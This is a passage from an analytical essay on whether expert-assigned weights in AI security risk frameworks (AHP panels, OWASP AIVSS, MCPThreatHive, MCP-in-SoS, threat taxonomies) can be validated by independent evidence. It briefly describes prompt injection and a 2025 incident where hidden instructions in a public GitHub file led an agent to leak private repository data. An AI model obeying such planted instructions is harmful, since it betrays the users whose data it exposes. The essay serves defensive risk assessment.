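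A reasonable expert could end up in the second expert's position. In the panel's table of probabilities and losses, ranking the categories by likelihood gives the reverse of ranking them by loss. An expert who takes "more important" to mean more frequent and one who takes it to mean more damaging will therefore give opposite rankings, and both can be perfectly consistent. Forman's remark that "it is possible to be perfectly consistent but consistently wrong," quoted in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023), applies to this case.

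Merging experts' comparisons can produce consistency that none of the experts had. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2014), in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, give an example with two experts whose comparisons are circular. If the example is applied to the three categories, one expert says that failure is extremely more important than leakage, leakage than misuse, and misuse than failure. The other says the opposite each time. Each has a consistency ratio of about 6.1, some sixty times the limit. AHP merges comparisons with a geometric mean, so each 9 from one expert combines with the other's 1/9 to give 1, and the merged matrix has equal weights and a ratio of 0. Brunelli and Fedrizzi conclude that checking the merged matrix can't replace checking the individual experts.

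### Consistency without experts

Someone who knows nothing about risk can produce perfectly consistent comparisons by choosing three weights at random, such as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and filling in the matrix with their ratios.

*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes UniScore, a system that rates texts such as product reviews. A language model scores two groups of texts on each criterion. The groups differ on some outside signal, such as the number of votes from readers, and a criterion gets more weight the more the two groups' scores on it differ. UniScore uses a formula to turn these differences into pairwise comparisons, which "enforces consistency by design". The weights may well be good, because data from readers helped to set them, but their consistency is not additional evidence that they are.

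*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of experts to weight ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are platforms where defenders practise against simulated attacks. The researchers prompted ChatGPT 5 to simulate a panel of four specialists, compare every pair of criteria, and verify that the consistency ratio was below 0.10. The ratio was 0.069. Realism got a weight of 0.317 and cost got 0.016.

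These weights affect the result. In the study's worked comparison, a smart-grid testbed called PowerCyber scores higher than ENIGMA, which simulates a vehicle's internal network, but with equal weights ENIGMA would win by 2.9 to 2.4. Kampourakis and colleagues say that their weights are illustrative until human experts and case studies confirm them. The low consistency ratio doesn't confirm them, because a language model can produce coherent comparisons without real knowledge of cyber ranges, though it may have absorbed a lot of it.

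The overall ratio also hides a larger contradiction. The matrix rates realism as 5 times as important as training effectiveness, and training effectiveness as 7 times as important as cost. Realism should then be 35 times as important as cost, but the matrix gives 9, the highest value on the scale. On their own, these three criteria have a ratio of 0.18 and would fail Saaty's test. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) makes the general criticism that large matrices can pass this test while containing many serious contradictions.

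People can also reach the limit by adjusting their answers. Bitton's experts had to revise until they met it, so their ratios passed partly because the procedure required it. Some revisions correct a real mistake, but others may only change whichever answer is easiest to change.

### The argument from consensus

The argument that consistent, agreeing experts must have produced valid weights has four premises:

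1. Each expert's judgments are free of serious contradictions.
2. The experts give similar weights.
3. They would be unlikely to do so unless they had all recognised the same fact.
4. That fact is the one the weights are meant to express.

If all four premises hold, the weights are probably right. The consistency ratio tests the first premise and measures of agreement test the second, but neither tests the other two.

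The first premise deserves some defence, because inconsistency is a real defect. For the expert who answered 2, 2 and 1, the weight on misuse is 0.57, 0.40 or 0.25, depending on which two answers the analyst uses, so the expert hasn't really given a weight. *A Monte Carlo Study of Pairwise Comparison* (2015) calls controlling such inconsistency "absolutely necessary". Brunelli and Fedrizzi, more cautiously, accept that consistency doesn't guarantee expertise, but argue that a good expert should be able to avoid contradictions, so contradictions suggest a poor grasp of the problem.

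That reading of a failed check is fair if the analyst has first ruled out the possibility that the scale was too short to express the expert's views. Passing is stronger evidence of careful answers when there are more categories. Obata and Shiraishi report that with four categories, only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible matrices on Saaty's scale are perfectly consistent, so an expert is very unlikely to produce one by answering at random. Careful answers can still be wrong, as the reversed expert shows.

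Agreement can be good evidence for a factual claim if the experts are competent and judge independently. Suppose three experts each have a 70% chance of being right about whether misuse causes more expected harm than leakage, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all three say yes, the odds that they are right are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or about 13 to 1. If each has only a 50% chance of being right, their agreement is not evidence either way. At 40%, the odds are more than 3 to 1 that they are all wrong. If all three got their answer from the same report, the second and third answers add no evidence to the first.

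The experts' competence therefore needs separate evidence. Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is a reason not to assume competence.

Kułakowski and colleagues state the usual assumption that honest and professional experts should give similar judgments. Even if that is true, similar judgments don't prove that experts are honest and professional, since a shared textbook or a leading question could also produce them. Kułakowski and colleagues are concerned about manipulation. In one of their examples, six experts prefer option 1, but option 2 wins after a dishonest organiser adds two experts who exaggerate the case for it. They propose giving less influence to experts whose answers are far from the group's or unusually inconsistent. This could stop the two added experts from changing the result, but it would also penalise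 a lone expert who had noticed a danger that the others had missed. The result would then look more like a consensus because the method had reduced the influence of dissent.

The fourth premise fails if the experts agree about something other than what the weights are supposed to mean. For example, they may all be rating how much attention a risk deserves, while the framework uses their weights to estimate expected loss.

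It also matters whether the question is factual. Saeri and colleagues describe their experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. They describe disagreements about who is responsible for those risks as largely normative, meaning that they depend on values. Weights involve both kinds of judgment. A panel of security experts might unanimously judge one attack to be as bad as 17 data leaks, while a panel of patients whose records could leak unanimously judges it to be as bad as five.

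## What independent validation requires

The security experts and the patients both need evidence from outside the panel to show that their weights are right, however firmly they agree among themselves. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s with tests of intelligence and personality, because a test could give consistent scores without measuring what its designers said it measured. They called a test valid if evidence supported the conclusions people drew from its scores.

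### Kinds of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described four kinds of validity. Each has a counterpart for risk frameworks.

| Kind | How psychologists check it | Counterpart for a risk framework |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Show that the questions sample the whole subject | Coverage: the categories include the threats they ought to |
| Concurrent | Compare the test with another measure taken at the same time | Agreement with another framework or panel |
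| Predictive | Compare the test with a criterion measured later | Scores or weights that match later harm |
| Construct | Test many different predictions, because no single criterion is good enough | Scores that behave as a theory of AI risk predicts |

Covering the right categories doesn't justify the weights assigned to them, because the panel in the running example could have the right three categories and still be wrong to give misuse a weight of 0.5.

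Agreement with another measure helps only if the other measure is good. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test for "compulsive rigidity" that looks at whether a patient counts the dots in a figure. A psychologist checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings and finds that the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as reliable a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. An organisation that checks its weights against another panel's severity ratings has the same problem, since nobody has shown that the other panel is more accurate.

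A rough criterion can still be useful at the start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted thermometers over touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted physical laws. Expert judgment could similarly serve as a first standard for AI risk, which better measures could later correct.

Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A composite score might be good enough for deciding which flaw to fix first but useless for estimating next year's losses, so each use needs its own evidence.

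*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between very different ways. If five experts fill in the same AHP questionnaire and give similar weights, their agreement is close to reliability. If an insurer's loss records then point to the same weights, that is evidence of validity.

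They also expected measures of different things to give different results. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word test for courtesy. The children were probably reporting a general impression of each classmate.

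A panel's organiser can check for the same problem by asking experts to rate likelihood and loss separately. In the panel's table, ranking the categories by probability gives the reverse of ranking them by loss. If experts give nearly identical ratings for likelihood and loss, they may be reporting how alarming each category feels.

### Validation in risk analysis

Engineers have used quantitative risk analysis since the 1970s to estimate the chance of disasters at nuclear plants and other hazardous sites. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found comparatively little academic research on whether such analyses are valid, even though several industries rely on them for design and licensing. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) examines three cases: an analysis of accident data, the siting of a liquefied gas plant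 and the design of a safety system. It concludes that risk assessments do not in general meet the criteria for reliability and validity, and that the extent to which they do depends partly on their purpose.

Analysts usually check a risk analysis by comparing its results with operating experience at similar sites, comparing them with a parallel analysis of the same site, or asking other experts to review them. Only the first check uses actual outcomes, because the other two compare judgments with other judgments. Rob Alexander of the University of York calls telling good risk analysis from bad a "black art".

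AI risk analysts have less experience to draw on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), informed by a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's open questions. It points out that the classical methods assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is hard for general-purpose AI. It calls for independent evaluation to accompany quantitative models.

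### Four conditions

These ideas lead to four conditions. Evidence can validate a weight only if:

1. it did not help to set the weight
2. it does not descend from the same sources as the weight
3. it could have come out otherwise
4. it bears on what the weight claims

A panel can break the first condition without noticing. Suppose system A causes more harm than system B, although the panel's formula scored B higher, 5.3 to 5.2. The panel moves 0.02 of weight from leakage to misuse. A now scores 5.32 and B scores 5.24, and the panel reports that its formula matches experience. But if B had caused more harm, the panel would have left the weights alone and reported the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data after any change to a test's scoring, so the panel would have to predict how much harm other systems will cause before it learns the results.

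Fresh evidence is hard to define. Every competent AI security expert has read about past incidents, so a strict definition would rule out all known history. Incidents that happen after the panel publishes its weights avoid this problem. The organiser could also hold back unpublished records, such as an insurer's claims files, until the weights are final.

### Sources that share their errors

OWASP's Top 10 for AI agents is a hard case for the second condition. Hundreds of experts contributed to its ranking of threats, but OWASP says the list is "largely based" on the ten "core risks" in AIVSS. Memory poisoning, cascading failures and supply-chain flaws therefore unsurprisingly appear on both lists. The differences are more informative. The Top 10 puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first, while AIVSS lists the corresponding risk last.

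Sources can share errors even when nobody copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts estimate the same quantity, each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors correlate at r. The variance of their average is

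σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five experts whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent experts, or 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8). A correlation of 0.8 would arise if 80% of the variance in each expert's error came from a report they had all read and the rest was independent.

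| Correlation of errors | 5 sources count as | 20 sources count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1 ÷ r, however many experts the organiser recruits. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

Shared errors also make a panel look more accurate than it is. Suppose each expert's estimate of the misuse weight has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors of five experts are independent, their average has a standard error of about 0.045. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average has a standard error of about 0.09, hardly better than one expert's. But the correlation also reduces the typical spread of the experts' answers from 0.10 to 0.045, so someone who judged panels by their agreement would trust the less accurate panel more.

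In the formula, r is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their answers. Experts who all know the truth give the same answer without sharing any error. To estimate r, an organiser therefore needs questions with known answers, such as Cooke's calibration questions. The simple formula also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated.

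### Evidence expected under any weights

The third condition follows from how evidence changes the odds between two claims. Suppose the panel says the misuse weight should be 0.5 and a critic says 0.3. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if 0.5 is right) ÷ P(evidence if 0.3 is right)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a respected list of threats would include misuse with a probability of 0.95 under either weight. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so finding misuse on the list does not change the odds. If some pattern of losses has a probability of 0.6 under the panel's weight and 0.2 under the critic's, observing it triples the odds in favour of the panel's weight.

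A validation test must be able to produce different results, but that is not enough. A coin can land heads or tails, but heads is equally likely whichever of two proposed weights is correct, so the toss is not evidence for either.

A year without any attacks is a harder case. The panel based its misuse weight on a yearly probability of 0.02 for a system that scores 10. Suppose another critic thinks the probability is 0.002, which would lower the weight to 0.09. The probability that one such system goes a year without an attack is 0.98 by the panel's estimate and 0.998 by the critic's. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a year without an attack provides almost no evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

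If 200 such systems all go the year without an attack, the probabilities are about 0.018 and 0.67, and the evidence favours the critic by 38 to 1. This assumes that attacks on different systems are independent and that someone would have noticed and recorded them. An absence of recorded attacks can be strong evidence about a weight, but only when there were enough opportunities for attacks to occur.

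### Evidence about something else

Evidence can meet the first three conditions and still be irrelevant to what the weight represents. For example, loss records can refute a prediction about harm, but not a judgment about how to trade one harm off against another.

Opinion surveys are the right kind of evidence for some weights, although they are usually weak evidence about risk. Suppose a hospital says its weights express what its patients would accept, and it treats one attack as being as bad as 17 leaks. It then surveys patients who had no part in setting the weights, and they consider an attack only as bad as five leaks. If the hospital's probabilities and other losses stay the same, its weight on misuse should fall from 0.5 to 0.23. The same patients' guesses about the yearly probability of an attack would be very weak evidence of that probability.

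### The AIVSS contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to AIVSS about the relative severity of the ten core risks. It calls the survey both "an external validation signal" and a "qualitative calibration input". It adds that the survey is one data point among many and is not meant to replace the scoring method.

AIVSS also lists the ten risks, which OWASP says are in descending order of "expert-assessed severity". The table compares that order with the order in which OWASP describes the survey results, which is assumed to be the survey's ranking. The last column gives the score of OWASP's worked example for each risk.

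| Risk | Place in list | Place in survey | Score of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 2 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | 8 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | 6 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 7 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 8 | 7 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 9 | 9 | 8.3 |
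| Goal manipulation | 10 | 3 | 7.1 |

The rank correlation between the list and the survey is 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the survey and the example scores is 0.13. This second comparison is weaker because each score belongs to one scenario, and OWASP chose a mild one for goal manipulation. Neither correlation supports the framework's ordering.

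The survey is not external, since the people who answered it had helped to develop the framework. If OWASP also uses it for calibration, it can't then serve as a test of the adjusted weights. Still, the contributors disagreed with the framework's order even though they had reasons to agree with their own document, which makes their disagreement more informative than agreement would have been.

The survey's main weakness as validation is that the contributors ranked ten risks, whereas the weights in AIVSS apply to ten factors, such as autonomy and memory. The formula counts these factors equally. If the survey results bear on the factors at all, they are evidence against weighting them equally. OWASP concludes from the survey that perceived severity depends primarily on autonomy, authorization boundaries and links to real-world systems, yet the formula gives an agent's autonomy the same weight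 as its variability or opacity.

OWASP also says its average scores support "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach" because the gap between the highest and lowest was only 31% of the possible range. But OWASP calls this a ranking survey, and average ranks bunch together when people rank things differently. If every contributor had ranked the ten risks from 1 to 10 in the same order, the averages would have covered the whole range. The 31% gap may therefore show disagreement about the risks rather than a shared view that they are nearly equal. If contributors instead rated each risk separately, they may have found the risks similarly severe, but that still wouldn't show how much each factor should count.

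Some of the mismatch may come from the question. OWASP says contributors' explanations suggest they ranked cascading failures low because such failures follow from earlier ones, not because the damage is small. People ranking root causes would reasonably give a different order from people ranking damage.

### MCPThreatHive's top score

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, present an open-source platform that collects reports of threats to MCP systems, uses a language model to sort them into 38 types, and scores them. The default formula is

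R = 0.35·L + 0.30·S + 0.20·I + 0.15·D

L is the severity of the impact, S is the attack's success rate, I is how long its effects persist, and D is how easy the attack is to carry out. All four range from 0 to 1. The platform multiplies R by 10, then by 1.20 if the attack works by influencing the model's reasoning, and caps the result at 10. Scores of 9 and above are Critical.

Shen and colleagues work through the score for direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override its intended ones:

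1. The inputs are L = 6/7, S = 0.85, I = 0.75 and D = 1.
2. The weighted sum is 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855.
3. Multiplying by 1.20 and by 10 gives 10.26, which the cap lowers to 10.

They say that this result "aligns with empirical evidence", and cite two earlier benchmarks for the claim that prompt injection is the best confirmed and most widely exploitable threat to MCP systems. The evidence may well be right about prompt injection, but it can't support the weights, because other weights give the same final score. With a weight of 0.25 on each factor, the sum is 0.864 and the score before the cap is 10.37. Reversing the four weights gives 10.48 before the cap, which lowers both scores to 10.

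No set of weights could have produced a score below Critical. The lowest of the four inputs is persistence, at 0.75, so putting all the weight on it would still give 0.75 × 12 = 9.0. Weights chosen at random, with every combination equally likely, would give a score of exactly 10 about 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the default weights and equal weights is 1.

The evidence also overlaps with the formula's inputs. Shen and colleagues define S as an empirical probability of exploitation, and D measures how easy the attack is. Evidence that prompt injection is easy to exploit therefore supports two of the scores, but does little to show how much those scores should count relative to impact or persistence.

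A useful test would compare threats whose ranking depends on the weights. Suppose threat X has the worst possible impact and lasting effects but is hard to carry out (L = 1, S = 0.4, I = 1, D = 0.33). Threat Y is easy to carry out but milder (L = 3/7, S = 0.9, I = 0.5, D = 1). Neither gets a multiplier.

| | Threat X | Threat Y |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 7.2 (High) | 6.7 (Medium) |
| Equal weights | 6.8 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |

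If later records showed that threats like X did more damage than threats like Y, that would be evidence for the default weights over equal ones, while the opposite result would be evidence against the default weights.

The paper's other check tests how the platform classifies incidents. Shen and colleagues gave it a news article about a 2025 incident in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub file led an agent to leak data from a private repository. The platform's labels, indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration, matched those of security researchers. However, the search query that found the article already contained the words "prompt injection". Shen and colleagues accept that they need a larger set of labelled incidents to measure accuracy, but even perfect accuracy would not test the four weights.

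They also let organisations change the weights to suit their own risk appetite, so the weights are partly a matter of preference, which evidence about attacks cannot test.

### Partly independent evidence

One could object that the four conditions are too strict. AI security is a small field whose experts read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often contribute to one another's frameworks, so almost no evidence would count if it had to be fully independent.

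Campbell and Fiske call independence "a matter of degree" and say that researchers can learn something about validity from methods that are not entirely independent. They do this by comparing correlations. If two methods share some error, all the correlations between them will be too high. But if ratings of the same trait still correlate more strongly than ratings of different traits, the excess is evidence that the methods are measuring the trait. They suggest that this relative validity may be all that researchers can hope for in practice.

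The effective-number formula supports this reply, and also shows that an organiser should look for more evidence from outsiders rather than from more insiders. Five insiders whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 1.19 independent sources. Adding five more insiders raises that to only 1.22. Adding one equally accurate outsider instead, whose errors are independent of theirs, raises it to 2.19 if the organiser gives the outsider enough weight in the average. If the outsider's errors correlate at 0.3 with each insider's, the total is still about 1.65.

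OWASP's contributors probably know more about agent security than most outsiders do. But even an independent outsider with twice an insider's error variance would add 0.5 to the effective number, while five more insiders would together add only 0.03. An outsider who is merely guessing would add almost nothing.

Evidence that is equally likely under every set of weights can't help choose between them, even if its sources are partly independent. Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds favoring one set of weights over another by 32, while five reports of a single such finding multiply them by only 2. Findings with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged, regardless of how many there are or how independent their sources are.

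## Threat taxonomies as evidence for weights

Most published threat taxonomies only list kinds of threats. To get weights from one, a panel has to convert the length of the list, the order of its entries or their labels into numbers. Taxonomies can still look like the outside evidence a panel needs, because other people wrote them and many experts respect them.

### What the taxonomies record

MITRE built ATLAS from attacks people had already carried out or demonstrated. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this makes ATLAS retrospective, like ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalogue it extends. OWASP's contributors choose and rank the entries in its Top 10 lists.

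The MIT AI Risk Repository combines existing taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, began with 43 documents and later added 31 that experts had recommended. They copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents into a database, keeping the original wording. They sorted the risks using a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and added categories for those that didn't fit, ending up with 24 subdomains in total.

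Some other taxonomies attach labels to their entries. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists flaws in software, and its Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists ways of exploiting them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists 37 risks that arise when AI systems hold accounts and passwords.

| Source | Entries | What a panel could turn into weights |
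|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies | Counts only |
| OWASP Top 10 for AI agents | 10 risks | Ranks |
| AIVSS core risks | 10 risks | Ranks, by severity as experts judge it |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks | Counts only |
| CWE | 399 software weaknesses | Likelihood labels, mostly missing |
| CAPEC | 615 attack patterns | Likelihood and severity labels, some missing |
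| Kurtz and Krawiecka | 37 risks | Severity labels |

None of these sources gives the rate at which each threat occurs.

### Counting entries

Suppose five of a taxonomy's ten entries concern misuse, three concern data leakage and two concern system failure. These shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 match the weights that the panel in the running example chose, so the panel might cite the taxonomy as confirmation.

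Then the taxonomy's editors split one leakage entry into leaks of customer data and leaks of staff data. Leakage now has 4 of 11 entries and a weight of 0.36, although the threats are the same. If they had split a misuse entry instead, misuse would have a weight of 0.55, and system A would overtake system B by 5.5 to 5.2.

Taxonomy editors split entries for reasons unrelated to risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, splits a risk if assessing it would take two different test methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. Its current total of 70 subcategories therefore depends partly on how auditors work.

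The MIT repository has a different problem because, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues note, it keeps equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries. An author who divides privacy into eight parts can add eight entries instead of one. The total also grows whenever the team adds documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, and the total later reached 1,725 from 74.

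Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they classified arise after an AI system's release and 13% before it. They don't treat such counts as measures of risk. They say the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover.

### Counting documents

Counting each document once removes the effect of splitting, but the result still depends on how broad the categories are. More than 75% of the documents in the MIT repository discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, while 7% discuss risks from several AI agents interacting. The first category has six subdomains, from inequality to energy use, and a document counts if it mentions any of them, whereas the second is a single subdomain.

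Document counts also lag behind technology. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with 18 frameworks, including laws, standards and research taxonomies. They found close matches for bias and fairness in 12 of the frameworks, but for agentic AI in only 5. They point out that legislators and standards bodies finished all the binding frameworks before or just as AI agents came into wide use. If a panel used these counts as weights, bias and fairness would get 2.4 times the weight of agentic AI, partly because of when the frameworks were published.

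Much larger counts are now possible. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how MIT researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mapped over 1,000 AI governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks. A count of how many documents cover each risk could help a company divide its compliance team's time, because many of the documents impose duties. Used this way, the count would be a policy weight, but it would be poor evidence of expected harm, since lawmakers can write often about a rare problem.

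### Converting ranks and labels

Decision analysts have several formulas for turning ranks into weights. In rank-sum weighting, the first of ten risks gets 10 shares, the second 9, and so on down to 1. In rank-reciprocal weighting, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10.

| Rank | Rank-sum weight | Rank-reciprocal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
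| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

When "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list for language model applications, its weight would have gone from 0.09 to 0.15 under the first formula and from 0.06 to 0.11 under the second. The gaps between weights come from the formula, because OWASP's contributors supplied only the order. Both formulas also give a weight of zero to the risk ranked eleventh, even if it only just missed the list.

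Severity labels have the same problem. If a panel uses CWSS's values, in which Critical is 1.0 and Medium is 0.6, a Critical category and a Medium category get weights of 0.63 and 0.38. If the panel instead scores Critical, High and Medium as 3, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Kurtz and Krawiecka's risk labels reflect legal duties as well as harm. They label each of their 37 risks Critical, High or Medium by combining impact with likelihood, drawing on recorded incidents, recognition in laws and standards, surveys of how common each problem is, and reports on known attackers. They rate passwords and keys that nobody ever changes as Critical partly because of evidence about harm: attackers exploited them in Silk Typhoon, an espionage campaign that US authorities attribute to China. They rate insufficient audit trails as Critical because the EU's AI Act and other laws require organisations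 to keep records, which is mainly evidence about legal duties. A panel that based a weight on the audit-trail label and then cited the AI Act as independent support would be counting the Act twice.

Kurtz and Krawiecka describe their ratings as structured expert assessment that still needs statistical validation. A panel that converts their labels into weights is therefore using another panel's judgments, in a less precise form than the original experts could have provided.

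### MCP-in-SoS

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, built a whole scoring system from MITRE's labels. They scanned the code of 222 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to tools and data. They found 15,962 weaknesses of 51 kinds, spread over 191 of the servers. To score each kind, they took five numbers from the CWE and CAPEC entries:

- LA, the likelihood of attack
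- LE, the likelihood that an attacker can exploit the weakness
- MI, the number of stages in development at which the weakness can enter the software
- TS, the typical severity of the attack
- CC, the number of kinds of consequence

They converted the labels into whole numbers, with High likelihood as 3, and multiplied:

risk = LA × LE × MI × TS × CC

CWE-639, a weakness that lets users get around authorization checks, has values of 3, 3, 1, 5 and 3, which multiply to a risk of 135. If MITRE's editors recorded a second stage at which this weakness can enter the code, the risk would double to 270, even if attackers exploited it no more often than before. This is the entry-counting problem again, but multiplication makes it worse. Counting kinds of consequence also means that a weakness with three minor consequences can outscore one whose only consequence is that an attacker takes over the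 server.

The product also depends on how far apart the labels are numerically, which MITRE never specified. Suppose Low, Medium and High stand for 1, 2 and 3. A weakness rated Medium on both likelihoods scores 2 × 2 = 4, and one rated High and Low scores 3 × 1 = 3. If High stood for 5 instead, the labels would stay in the same order, but the second weakness would score 5 and overtake the first.

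The likelihood of exploitation is missing from 76.4% of the CWE entries, and the likelihood of attack from 43.9% of the CAPEC entries. When one was missing, Kumar and colleagues filled it in with the other. The formula then multiplies the same judgment by itself, so if High stands for 3 and Low for 1, a High label counts nine times as much as a Low one instead of three times. They completed five of the 51 kinds by hand. CWE-639 had no CAPEC entry, so they took its values from path traversal, a weakness that lets attackers reach files outside the permitted folder.

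The highest resulting score is 100, for incorrect permissions on critical resources. Database injection scores 83.3. The weakness behind prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf, scores 5.0. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this score may not reflect the true risk, which depends on what the server can access. They also repeat MITRE's warning that its likelihood and severity values vary widely between settings and may be wrong for a particular case.

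The table groups the weaknesses by four parts of an MCP server. It compares each part's share of the weaknesses with its share of the total risk, which weights each weakness by its score.

| Part of the server | Share of weaknesses | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (such as login and authorization) | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| Resources (such as files and data) | 29.2% | 19.1% |
| Tools | 9.9% | 21.2% |
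| Prompts | 3.9% | 2.6% |

A framework that needed a weight for tools could take 0.10 from the first column or 0.21 from the second. The difference comes entirely from MITRE's labels and counts. The first column is better evidence because the researchers observed these weaknesses in real code. But it shows how common the weaknesses are, not how often anyone exploits them or what the damage costs.

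The low figure for prompts also reflects the study's scope, which excluded the effects of prompt injection on the AI model itself. OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications puts prompt injection first. A panel could therefore find one respected source that puts it at the top and another that puts it near the bottom, because the two cover different parts of the system.

### Taxonomies with common ancestors

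When two taxonomies agree, one may have copied from the other. AIVSS includes a table that links each entry in OWASP's Top 10 for AI agents to one main AIVSS risk and two secondary ones. OWASP says the table shows how each entry aligns with, overlaps or "is derived from" the AIVSS risks. Because an entry may be derived from the risk it is linked to, a link such as the one for supply-chain flaws can't corroborate either list.

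A panel can't derive weights from the links either. Tool misuse and access control violation are each the main risk for two Top 10 entries. AIVSS's own contributors ranked insecure interaction with critical systems second of the ten risks, but it isn't the main risk for any entry, so a panel that counted only main links would give it a weight of zero. Counting secondary links as well would give it 3 of 30 links and a weight of 0.10.

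The same thing happens across the wider field, though its extent is hard to measure. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations to and from documents they had already included, so at least 13 of the 43 cite, or are cited by, another document in the set. The true number is probably higher, because some of the other 30, which the team found by different means, surely cite each other too. Citing a taxonomy doesn't always mean copying it, since an author may cite one to reject it.

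Some taxonomies build directly on others. Slattery and colleagues started from Weidinger's taxonomy partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited in their review. The review also includes those related papers, so a count of its documents includes one line of work several times. Kurtz and Krawiecka drew on both the MIT repository and OWASP's list for language models. A panel that cites all three as separate support for including a risk may be citing the same few authors repeatedly. By the effective-number formula, 74 sources count as fewer than two independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.5.

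Frameworks that take their categories from the same source may still get their numbers from different ones. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues took its 24 domains from the MIT repository, but its experts supplied new probabilities for them, so those probabilities are separate judgments.

### From matching categories to valid weights

A match between a panel's categories and entries in respected taxonomies is not evidence for the panel's weights, though it is probably part of what a panel means when it says that its weights match the taxonomies. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, Aydin (2025), an independent researcher, matched seven ways of manipulating an AI system's reasoning to entries in OWASP's language model list and in ATLAS. Two of them, identity confusion and attention hijacking, both correspond to OWASP's entry for prompt injection, but their typical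 success rates in experiments without defences were 22% and 94% respectively. Aydin derived the risk scores from these measurements. The OWASP entry alone would have given no basis for scoring the two differently.

The panel may be making the stronger claim that numbers derived from the taxonomies are close to its weights. But one can derive such numbers in so many ways that some are likely to be close. The table shows the weights one could derive for goal manipulation from OWASP's own documents.

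| Source and method | Weight of goal manipulation |
|---|---|
| AIVSS list, rank-sum | 0.02 |
| AIVSS list, rank-reciprocal | 0.03 |
| Links to the Top 10, main only | 0.10 |
| Links to the Top 10, all | 0.13 |
| Top 10 list, rank-sum | 0.18 |
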